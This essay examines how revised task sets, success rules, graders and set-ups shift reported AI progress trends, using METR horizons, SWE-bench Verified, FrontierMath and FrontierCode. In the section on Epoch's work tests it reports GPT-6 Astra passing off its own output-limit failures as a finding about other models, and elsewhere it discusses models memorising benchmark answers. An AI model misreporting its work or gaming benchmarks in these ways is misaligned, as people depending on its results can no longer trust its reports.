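# How changes of definition alter reported trends in AI progress and safety

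## How a change of definition becomes a change in the trend

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its best-known statistic is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. In January 2026 METR revised the tasks it uses to calculate this statistic, and its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

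The two figures rest mostly on the same models, so the gap between them has little to do with what AI systems did in those years. Claims about how fast AI is progressing, or whether it is getting safer, nearly always depend on a series of values for one metric at successive dates, which the publisher presents as comparable. Examples include scores on a benchmark (a collection of problems with a way of grading the answers), the distances self-driving cars cover between human takeovers, and the failure rates AI companies publish for their own models. Definitional drift is a change over time in what a metric counts while its name stays the same. Calling a change drift does not imply wrongdoing, since drift may be deliberate, well argued and openly announced. It still affects the reported trend, and a reader who sees only the trend cannot tell how much of it came from changes in the AI systems.

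### The parts of a metric

A metric of this kind has up to five parts that can change. The task set is the collection of problems the system works on. The success rule determines which attempts count as successes, including who or what grades them, how many tries the system gets, and how to treat attempts that involved cheating. The set-up covers the other test conditions, such as tools, prompts, computing budget and the software (often called a scaffold) that lets a model act as an agent. Where people supervise the system, the metric also needs a rule for what counts as an intervention, meaning a human action that takes over from the system, corrects it or helps it. Many results mean little without a baseline, which is the human or earlier-system performance used for comparison.

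These choices can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran an open coding model, DeepSWE-preview, on the 500 software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With one scaffold, the model solved 31.4% of the problems at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at a temperature of 0, where temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The success rule had a larger effect. With a different scaffold, the model solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt, 52.9% if one success in five attempts was enough, and 15.5% if all five had to succeed.

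Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, expresses the same idea as an equation, in which a score is a function of the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date, plus an error term. Costa uses the equation to show what a trend line assumes, and does not try to estimate all its terms. It has no separate term for human help or a human baseline, which is reasonable for an ordinary benchmark but would leave out much of what matters in a self-driving report.

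The parts also differ in how hard it is to undo a change. The version numbers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, reflect this difference. When the first digit changes, users need to rerun the tests, because the tasks, prompts, tools or resources are different. When the second changes, they need only regrade the old attempts, because only the checking of answers has changed. When the third changes, they can reuse old results as they are.

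### Splitting a reported change in two

Suppose model A solves 40 tasks out of 100. The benchmark's maintainers then drop 20 tasks that neither A nor its successor, B, can solve. B solves 48 of the remaining 80. The published score has risen from 40% to 60%, so the reported gain would be 20 points.

| | Old set (100 tasks) | New set (80 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 48% | 60% |

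The series shows only the top left and bottom right cells. To see what the 20 points consist of, someone has to fill in one of the others, which takes an overlap run: measuring the same system under both definitions. The reported change then splits exactly:

reported change = change in systems under one fixed definition + effect of switching definitions

Under the new definition, model B scores 10 points higher than model A (60% against 50%), and the change of definition added 10 points to A's score. Under the old definition, B scores 8 points higher (48% against 40%), and the change added 12 points to B's score. Either way, the total is 20 points. Neither 8 nor 10 is the single correct measure of the improvement, because its size in percentage points depends on which tasks are used.

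Economists have long faced this problem in measuring inflation. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, but people buy different things from one year to the next, so the statistician has to choose a basket. *Consumer Price Index Theory* (Diewert, 2023) sets out the standard options. The Laspeyres index prices the old basket in both periods, and the Paasche index prices the new one in both. Diewert regards the two baskets as equally representative, which makes it sensible to average the results, and the Fisher index is their geometric mean. None of these formulas divides this year's cost of the new basket by last year's cost of the old one, which would count a change in what people buy as a change in prices. Treating a rise from 40% to 60% on a benchmark as progress makes the same mistake if the benchmark's tasks changed between the two scores.

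In one respect, AI measurement is harder than the comparison with price indexes suggests. The index formulas assume that the statistician knows the price of every product in both periods, but anyone who wants to run an old model on a new test may find that its developer has withdrawn it.

### Level and slope

In the example, the two answers differ in points but agree as ratios. B's score is 1.2 times A's on both the old and new sets, and the revision multiplied both scores by 1.25. The reported rise is the product of these two factors, 1.5. The ratios matter because doubling times are calculated from them.

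If a time horizon grows as H = H₀ × 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time, then multiplying every value by a constant c changes H₀ but not D. On a logarithmic chart, the line moves up or down but keeps the same slope, and the date on which it crosses a given threshold shifts by D × log₂ c.

If an early system has a horizon of 10 minutes and another, two years later, has a horizon of 160 minutes, the horizon has doubled four times in 730 days, or about once every 183 days. A revision that halves both horizons gives 5 and 80 minutes, which is still four doublings. If the revision halves only the early one, the horizons become 5 and 160 minutes, which is five doublings, or one every 146 days. Progress then looks a quarter faster, although neither system has changed. METR's January revision also made the trend steeper, by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising the one for GPT-5.

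Costa tried to measure how far the revision departed from a plain shift by fitting a line between the logarithms of the old and new horizons of seven systems. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, not far from METR's 131. The two figures come from the same measurements, so their agreement is not an independent check. By Costa's own calculation, a comparison of only seven systems would reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1.

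A large error in the level of a trend can have little effect on a forecast. The online analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's time horizons for 80% reliability, as opposed to 50%, are too high by roughly a factor of ten, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignore how much the hard tasks lower the horizon. Yet correcting this moves forecast dates by no more than about a year, since it shifts the whole line. The effect of a change in slope, however, keeps growing. After three years from the same starting point, a doubling time of 131 days gives a horizon more than three times as long as a doubling time of 165 days does.

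The effect of an error on the trend also depends on where in the series it falls. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the slope of the long-run trend, because the trend spans several orders of magnitude. Conventions for timing humans could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and METR considered it important to apply them consistently. METR is more concerned about the longest tasks. Human times for most of these tasks are estimated rather than measured, so a systematic error in the estimates would affect recent models and could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

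All of this assumes a logarithmic scale, and whether a revision is "only a shift" depends on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on its harder successor MMLU-Pro. Using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, the slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976, close to the slope of 1 that a pure shift would give. It was 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on the logarithm of the percentages. A claim that a change of benchmark left the trend intact is therefore incomplete without the scale.

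### Other reasons a score moves

Random noise produces jumps that look like drift. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times with nothing changed between runs, and the best and worst runs of a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be due to chance. Repeating runs reduces the effect of noise but does not correct for drift, because ten runs under a new definition give a more precise value for that definition without making it any more comparable with values under the old one.

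Two further problems make a score a less reliable measure of ability without any change of definition. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls them "benchleaking" and "benchmaxxing". Benchleaking means that the test questions got into the training data. After answering one question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out others from the same test word for word, reproducing 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval together with their reference solutions. Benchmaxxing means that a developer tunes a model towards a benchmark without training on its test questions. One sign of it is a score that falls sharply when the tasks change slightly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 83.8% of 89 software tasks in their familiar form and 68.0% of modified versions, though some of that drop could be because the modified tasks are harder.

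Benchmaxxing is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) invokes the law in its study of a popular AI ranking. The task set and the success rule can stay identical for years while this happens, so even a well-documented series may mislead.

Remedies for leaked questions, however, do cause drift. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an adjusted score that marks every leaked question as wrong. Under that rule, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models tested. The adjustment is deliberately severe, since the model might have solved some of those questions without the leak. It also changes the definition of success, so plotting the 68.55 after an older model's unadjusted score would be misleading. Other cases are less clear.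 *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists better prompting, stronger scaffolding and updated graders among the things that can raise a score without memorisation. A better scaffold may matter to a customer, but it is part of the set-up, so a claim that the *model* improved has to exclude its effect.

### Justified revisions, and progress that disappears

None of this is a reason to freeze definitions. National statistical offices have strong reasons to keep their methods unchanged, yet *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2020) treats the occasional redesign of a survey as inevitable. The OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) advises that a complete break in a series may be better than continuing with outdated concepts that no longer approximate reality. It also distinguishes breaks caused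 by a change of measurement from those caused by events in the world, such as a war or a new tax, and adds that many small changes of method have no appreciable effect.

A revision can be justified even if comparing figures across it is unfair. METR considers its new tasks better overall, and worth a slight change in the quantity it estimates. That choice is defensible, and METR published both sets of estimates. The comparison becomes misleading when someone takes the old figure from one year and the new figure from the next and attributes the whole difference to AI. Good revisions may even be riskier for careless readers, because nobody sees a need to keep running the inferior old version.

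Drift can make systems look worse as easily as it can make them look better. Suppose the maintainers in the example of models A and B drop 20 tasks that both models solve, for the sensible reason that such tasks no longer tell models apart. A now scores 20 out of 80, or 25%, and B scores 28 out of 80, or 35%. The published series falls from A's original 40% to B's 35%, although B solves every task A does and eight more. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed two tasks because they no longer told models apart. The same release dropped two tasks over model refusals and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task. Under that limit, the strongest models rarely or never ran out of time. Those changes would tend to raise scores, so a reader could not guess the direction of the net effect without a rerun.

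Replacing an easy test with a hard one has a similar effect. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* notes that OpenAI's material on GPT-5 distinguishes older standard evaluations from newer, harder ones, and that the lower scores on the newer set do not simply mean that performance got worse.

A moving baseline can hide progress even when every measurement is correct. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model crosses if it makes progress run at least five times as fast as the trend for three months. The paper requires the trend to be fitted to a fixed period. Suppose instead that the rate of progress doubles every year and that analysts take the previous year's rate as the trend. Each year they will find progress running at twice the trend, well short of five times, even though after three years it will be eight times as fast as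 when they started.

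## What counts as a success on a benchmark

Even when the tasks stay the same, a benchmark score depends on how many attempts a model gets, whether partly correct work earns credit, and who or what judges the result.

### How many attempts

The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. Under pass@k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter rule, sometimes written pass^k, requires all k attempts to succeed. With majority voting, the evaluator grades only the answer that the model gave most often.

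If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the all-k rule gives p^k. The table shows the results for five attempts. Its majority column assumes only two possible answers.

| One attempt | At least one of five | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

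The choice of rule changes when progress appears to happen. As single-attempt success rises from 10% to 50%, the "any" score rises 56 points and the "all" score 3. From 50% to 90%, the gains are reversed. The "any" rule makes sense where an easy check can pick out the attempt that worked, such as running a software exploit. The "all" rule is closer to what matters to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

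Real attempts are far from independent, because some tasks are beyond a model and others are easy for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes results from six GPT-5 runs on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a mixed task, its single-attempt score is 50%, and five attempts give about 66% under "any" and 34% under "all". The formulas for independent attempts would give 97% and 3%. The coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested shows the same clustering. From its single-attempt score, the formulas predict 88% under "any" and 0.5% under "all", but the measured results were 52.9% and 15.5%. Nobody can reliably convert a published pass@1 into a pass@5 by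 formula, so a series that switches between them needs new runs or the old attempt-by-attempt records.

Evaluators who keep those records usually run more than k attempts. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval in 2021, ran n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random draw of k from the n would contain at least one success: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one success in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 50%. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, and that formula's estimates are too low on average.

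Model announcements sometimes report scores under more than one rule for success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, includes results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, against 55.9% and 68.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI labels the figures and gives both for each model, so readers can see that Astra leads by 32 points on one attempt and 31 within four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would give a misleading lead of 43 points. The summary table further down gives only the single-attempt scores and doesn't label them as such.

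A note in the same announcement describes scores as "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before answering. This is another best-of-several rule, since random noise partly determines which setting scores highest. The research group Epoch AI openly uses such a rule for the game Earthborne Rangers, where a model's headline score is the better of two scored playthroughs. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two exceeds the model's mean by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, so models with more variable scores gain more from the rule.

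Sometimes the choice of success rule hardly matters. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who rank models on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, found that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once (95%). Assuming three runs per task, it must have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time (86% or 90%). The model scored between 86% and 95% under all three rules because it solved most tasks and did so consistently.

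### Partial credit and sudden jumps

Suppose a task takes L steps and the grader accepts the result only if every step is right. A model with an independent chance p of getting each step right succeeds with probability p^L. With 20 steps, 80% accuracy per step gives a score of 1%, 90% gives 12%, 95% gives 36% and 99% gives 82%. Raising accuracy per step from 80% to 90% adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 90% to 99%, a gain of nearly the same size, adds 70. Someone who sees only the final scores would conclude that the model learned the task suddenly.

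This arithmetic was behind a dispute about "emergent abilities", a term that Wei, Tay and colleagues applied in 2022 to abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps in ability came mostly from the scoring. In the benchmark collection BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two all-or-nothing metrics. When they tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic and counted the wrong symbols in each answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also blamed small test sets. A model with a true success rate of 1% will often score zero on 100 questions and so appear to lack the ability.

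Jason Wei answered that all-or-nothing scoring often measures what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful for being close. Du and colleagues replied differently in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), plotting performance against a model's prediction error on its training text rather than against its size. On several tasks, performance stayed at chance level until that error fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. Scoring therefore explains many of the jumps but probably not all. For claims about trends, it is safest to treat a sudden rise in an exact-match score as weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, though the model may well have become useful for new tasks just as suddenly.

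The same gap between partial and full credit appears in tests of office work. AA-Briefcase gives models multi-week projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads and data files, and grades the results against a list of separate criteria. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's article *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

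Epoch ran a similar test using its own staff's work. In a round published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces had a person submitted it. Work can meet many of a rubric's criteria and still have a central flaw. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test.

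Epoch's next round, published on 17 November, tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, although those two models top Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. AI had also failed every task in an earlier trial by the Epoch researcher Anson Ho. A pass-or-fail rule therefore shows no progress between the trials, and it would still show none if models went from meeting 65% of the criteria to meeting 95%.

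The choice of tasks also explains part of that flatness. Hong and colleagues mention that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on most first tries, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Dropping the task is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means that models can improve steadily while the result stays at "no task passed" for two successive rounds.

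### Automatic tests and review of whole work

Programming benchmarks usually grade a model's code with automatic tests, but code that passes may not be good enough for a project to accept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions in full, looking for faults in function, test coverage, documentation, formatting and general code quality. None was ready to merge into the project. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of human work on average.

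In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that 100% means the model's patches were accepted as often as the human ones. Acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

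The 2025 study found no acceptable patches and the 2026 study found roughly half of the test-passing ones acceptable, but the two used different definitions. In 2025, missing tests counted against a submission, and all four test-passing submissions had that fault. In 2026, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The tasks also differed, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines in the first study and about 17 in the second. METR warns that the results are not strictly comparable.

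In June 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode, a reusable benchmark that tries to capture maintainers' judgement (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers write the grading criteria for each task. Version 1.1 combined hidden tests with a rubric covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and project conventions, according to Epoch AI's review, *FrontierCode 1.1*. Epoch AI's verdict on the benchmark was "Not enough info".

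Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, raised the requirements for correctness, design and thoroughness. The score is a weighted sum of rubric items, except that a solution failing any "blocking" criterion gets zero. This puts it between partial credit and all-or-nothing. Cognition published scores for six models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
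|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

In this overlap run, which scored the same models on both versions, scores did not all shift by the same amount. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 8 points to 22, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the stricter grading because Cognition also replaced the tasks. The reference solutions in 2.0 change 89% more lines of code on average.

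A benchmark's name can also mislead, because it can cover several different scores. OpenAI's announcement lists two scores for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode version 1.1, 53.3% on the harder "Main" subset and 64.5% on the "Extended" one. With the version 2.0 score, the model has three FrontierCode scores, which span 22 points. OpenAI says it ran Astra with an instruction to follow project conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code", and that the instruction was similar to the one in its coding product and not optimised for the benchmark. This may reflect how people use the model, but an earlier model tested without the instruction might have lost points because it wasn't told the standards it was graded on.

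### When a stricter grader changes the slope

A stricter grader accepts some fraction q of the attempts that pass the tests. If a model passes the tests with probability p, its strict score is p × q. If q is the same for every model, stricter grading lowers all scores by the same proportion. The relative improvement from one model to the next is unchanged, but the gains in percentage points are smaller, so the strict line looks flatter on a chart of percentages.

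The slope changes when q changes. Over time, q could fall if developers train models against automatic tests, because the models would improve fastest at what tests can check. METR raised this concern in 2025, but observed that agents made decent progress on documentation and the other untested goals. q could equally rise if models that have mastered the tests start to write cleaner code.

METR's 2026 study has some evidence that a lenient grader, such as a test suite, can either overstate progress or hide it. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the test score rose a lot, but so did the number of test-passing patches that maintainers rejected because the code did not do its job. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed the tests on nearly the same number of tasks, 60 and 63, although the maintainers saw an improvement, mostly in code quality.

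Across all five models, the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. METR rightly calls this weak evidence. Restricting the comparison to models that were the best available at their release reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

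The difference in growth also depends on whether it is measured in points or relative to the average. METR's results with and without the 68% adjustment together imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year from an average of 58%, and that maintainers' unadjusted acceptance rose by 12 or 13 points a year from an average of 23%. Relative to those averages, the yearly gains are about 49% and 55%. The study therefore gives strong evidence that test scores overstate how much AI code is ready to merge, but very little evidence that they overstate how fast that share is growing.

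### What each kind of grader costs

Automatic tests are cheap and quick, and they give the same result on the same code every time. Tracking a trend requires these properties, which let an evaluator apply last year's tests to this year's model without hiring anyone. But tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written to check one particular fix can reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 tasks had a patch that failed the tests but that maintainers would have accepted.

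Human reviewers catch problems that tests miss, but they disagree with one another and with their own projects' past decisions, as the 68% figure shows. Human review also takes a lot of work, especially for measuring trends. METR's study had about 60 test-passing patches from each recent model. Reviewers would need to read nearly 400 from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 50% between them. A sample can therefore be large enough to show a gap in level but far too small to show a change in slope.

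Using an AI model as the judge might avoid the expense, but Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that such a judge shares the weaknesses of the AI workers it grades. It gives the example of a fake 3D design, which a judge could detect only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry. A judge that cannot reliably operate the software cannot do this. It also cites OpenAI's results on GDPval, a test of professional work, where the automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. That may be good enough for ranking models. When results are compared over time, however, a new version of the judge would change what counts as a success, even if the rubric stayed the same.

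METR notes that maintainers' expectations of a patch may shift substantially as agents write and review more of the code. The definition of success in a yearly survey of maintainers would then change even if the instructions stayed the same. Asking maintainers to judge the same old patches each year would reveal the shift.

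## Benchmarks whose tasks were replaced or removed

Maintainers revise a benchmark's tasks for different reasons, and the reason usually determines whether scores rise or fall. Removing broken tasks raises scores because no system could reliably earn credit on them. Replacing old tasks with harder ones lowers scores. Testing a system on only some of the tasks can raise or lower its score, depending on whether it would have solved the missing ones. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, have between them gone through all of these changes.

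### SWE-bench and its "Verified" tasks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report, that developers have since resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests hidden from the model. The first group fails on the original code and passes once the issue is resolved. The second group passes both before and after the developers' fix, and checks that the model's edit has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

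Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, the tests required a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people judging each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of them. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longest ones as it could, and named the result SWE-bench Verified.

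GPT-4o, run with an agent program called Agentless, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench set and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. In August 2024, the best systems on the public leaderboard scored 20% on the original set and 43% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection. Someone looking for the state of the art "on SWE-bench" that month could therefore have found 20%, 33% or 43%.

Reviewers estimated that more than 90% of the Verified tasks would take a developer less than an hour, against 77.8% of the originals. To check whether the doubling came from dropping hard tasks rather than broken ones, OpenAI compared scores within bands of difficulty. If Verified only had a larger share of easy tasks, scores within each band would have stayed the same, as they apparently did for Lite. But they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks.

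If a share *b* of the tasks is impossible, removing them multiplies every model's score by 1/(1 − *b*). OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, so if all of those had been impossible, GPT-4o's score would have roughly tripled, to about 50%. It only doubled, so GPT-4o must have been solving roughly 8% of the removed tasks. This fits OpenAI's view that its filter was probably too strict. OpenAI introduced more reliable testing software at the same time, which may account for a little of the rise.

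### Scores on 477 of the 500 tasks

In 2025 OpenAI began to publish scores on 477 of the Verified tasks. Its *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports 54.6% for GPT-4.1 and explains that the other 23 tasks could not run on the company's infrastructure. It also reports a score of 52.1% with those 23 counted as failures. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9% for GPT-5 with the same 23 tasks left out, but does not include the lower figure, which would be 71.5% by the same calculation.

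If a share *f* of the tasks is missing and a system scores *s* on the others, its score on the full set must lie between *s*(1 − *f*) and *s*(1 − *f*) + *f*. For GPT-5, the range is 71.5% to 76.1%. Two days before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had announced a score of 74.5% on all 500 tasks, with a note that OpenAI's figures covered only 477. GPT-5's published score was 0.4 points higher, but on the full set GPT-5 could have scored from 3 points lower to about 1.5 points higher.

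The lower end of that range is unlikely. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch also leaves out tasks, in its case 16 that do not run reliably on its systems. Epoch calculated that dropping them would change GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Earlier leaderboard runs had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. Epoch's 16 tasks may not all be among OpenAI's 23, but both lists consist of tasks with technical problems, such as tests that need network access, and there is no obvious reason why those tasks should be especially hard. OpenAI's omission also has little effect on its own trend, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were both tested without the same tasks. It matters mainly when comparing companies with close scores, though it would matter much more if a developer chose which tasks to skip after seeing the results.

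A change of set-up had a larger effect. In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its agent software, test environments and limits on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and scores improved significantly. Epoch reran key models, and its default chart now shows only results from the new set-up. The chart therefore covers fewer models, but it doesn't show a jump in February caused by the upgrade.

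### Why OpenAI gave up on the Verified set

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

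The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so valid repairs failed unless the model happened to choose it. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the task description. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults.

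The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for a strong model. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set, which already exceeds the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI once estimated. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. OpenAI's choice of sample also helps explain why METR's reviewers rarely came across overly strict tests, since such tests should be concentrated among the tasks that models keep failing.

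If nobody could solve those 82 tasks, a perfect model would score 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% was already close to that. Scores would then have levelled off even if models were still improving at the same rate.

Models solved some of the flawed tasks, however, apparently because they had seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with approximately which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the set. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or details of the problem statement word for word.

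Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so the net error could be in either direction. On a set of 500, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months. The scores alone could not rule out memorization as the cause of that gain, though they did not prove it either, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing the scores and recommended the public part of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, until better private tests were ready. It had found some leaked material there too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

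### Two FrontierMath scores for o3

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, which Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A model can run Python code, and gets a point only for a correct final answer.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own result for o3, which was closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

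Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for gaps between OpenAI's scores and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from February 2025. OpenAI may also have had more powerful agent software and a larger computing budget. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025). The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease version of o3, said that the public version was a different model and that all its computing tiers were smaller. BusinessGhana carried that statement and noted that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

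Epoch did not measure how much each of these possible explanations contributed. The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap if the larger set contains the smaller one. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, which would be 15.5% of 290 even if o3 had failed every added problem. At least a third of the 15-point gap must then come from the computing budget, the software, the model or chance. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the smaller o3-mini had a similar gap, with 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch.

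The high December figure later made progress look slower than it was. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 26.3% for GPT-5 and, in the same table, 15.8% for the released o3, which means GPT-5 solved two-thirds more problems. Comparing GPT-5 with o3's original 25% instead suggests almost no progress in eight months.

### How much the revision of Tier 4 explains

The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, set by GPT-6 Astra, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch revised the problems between those dates.

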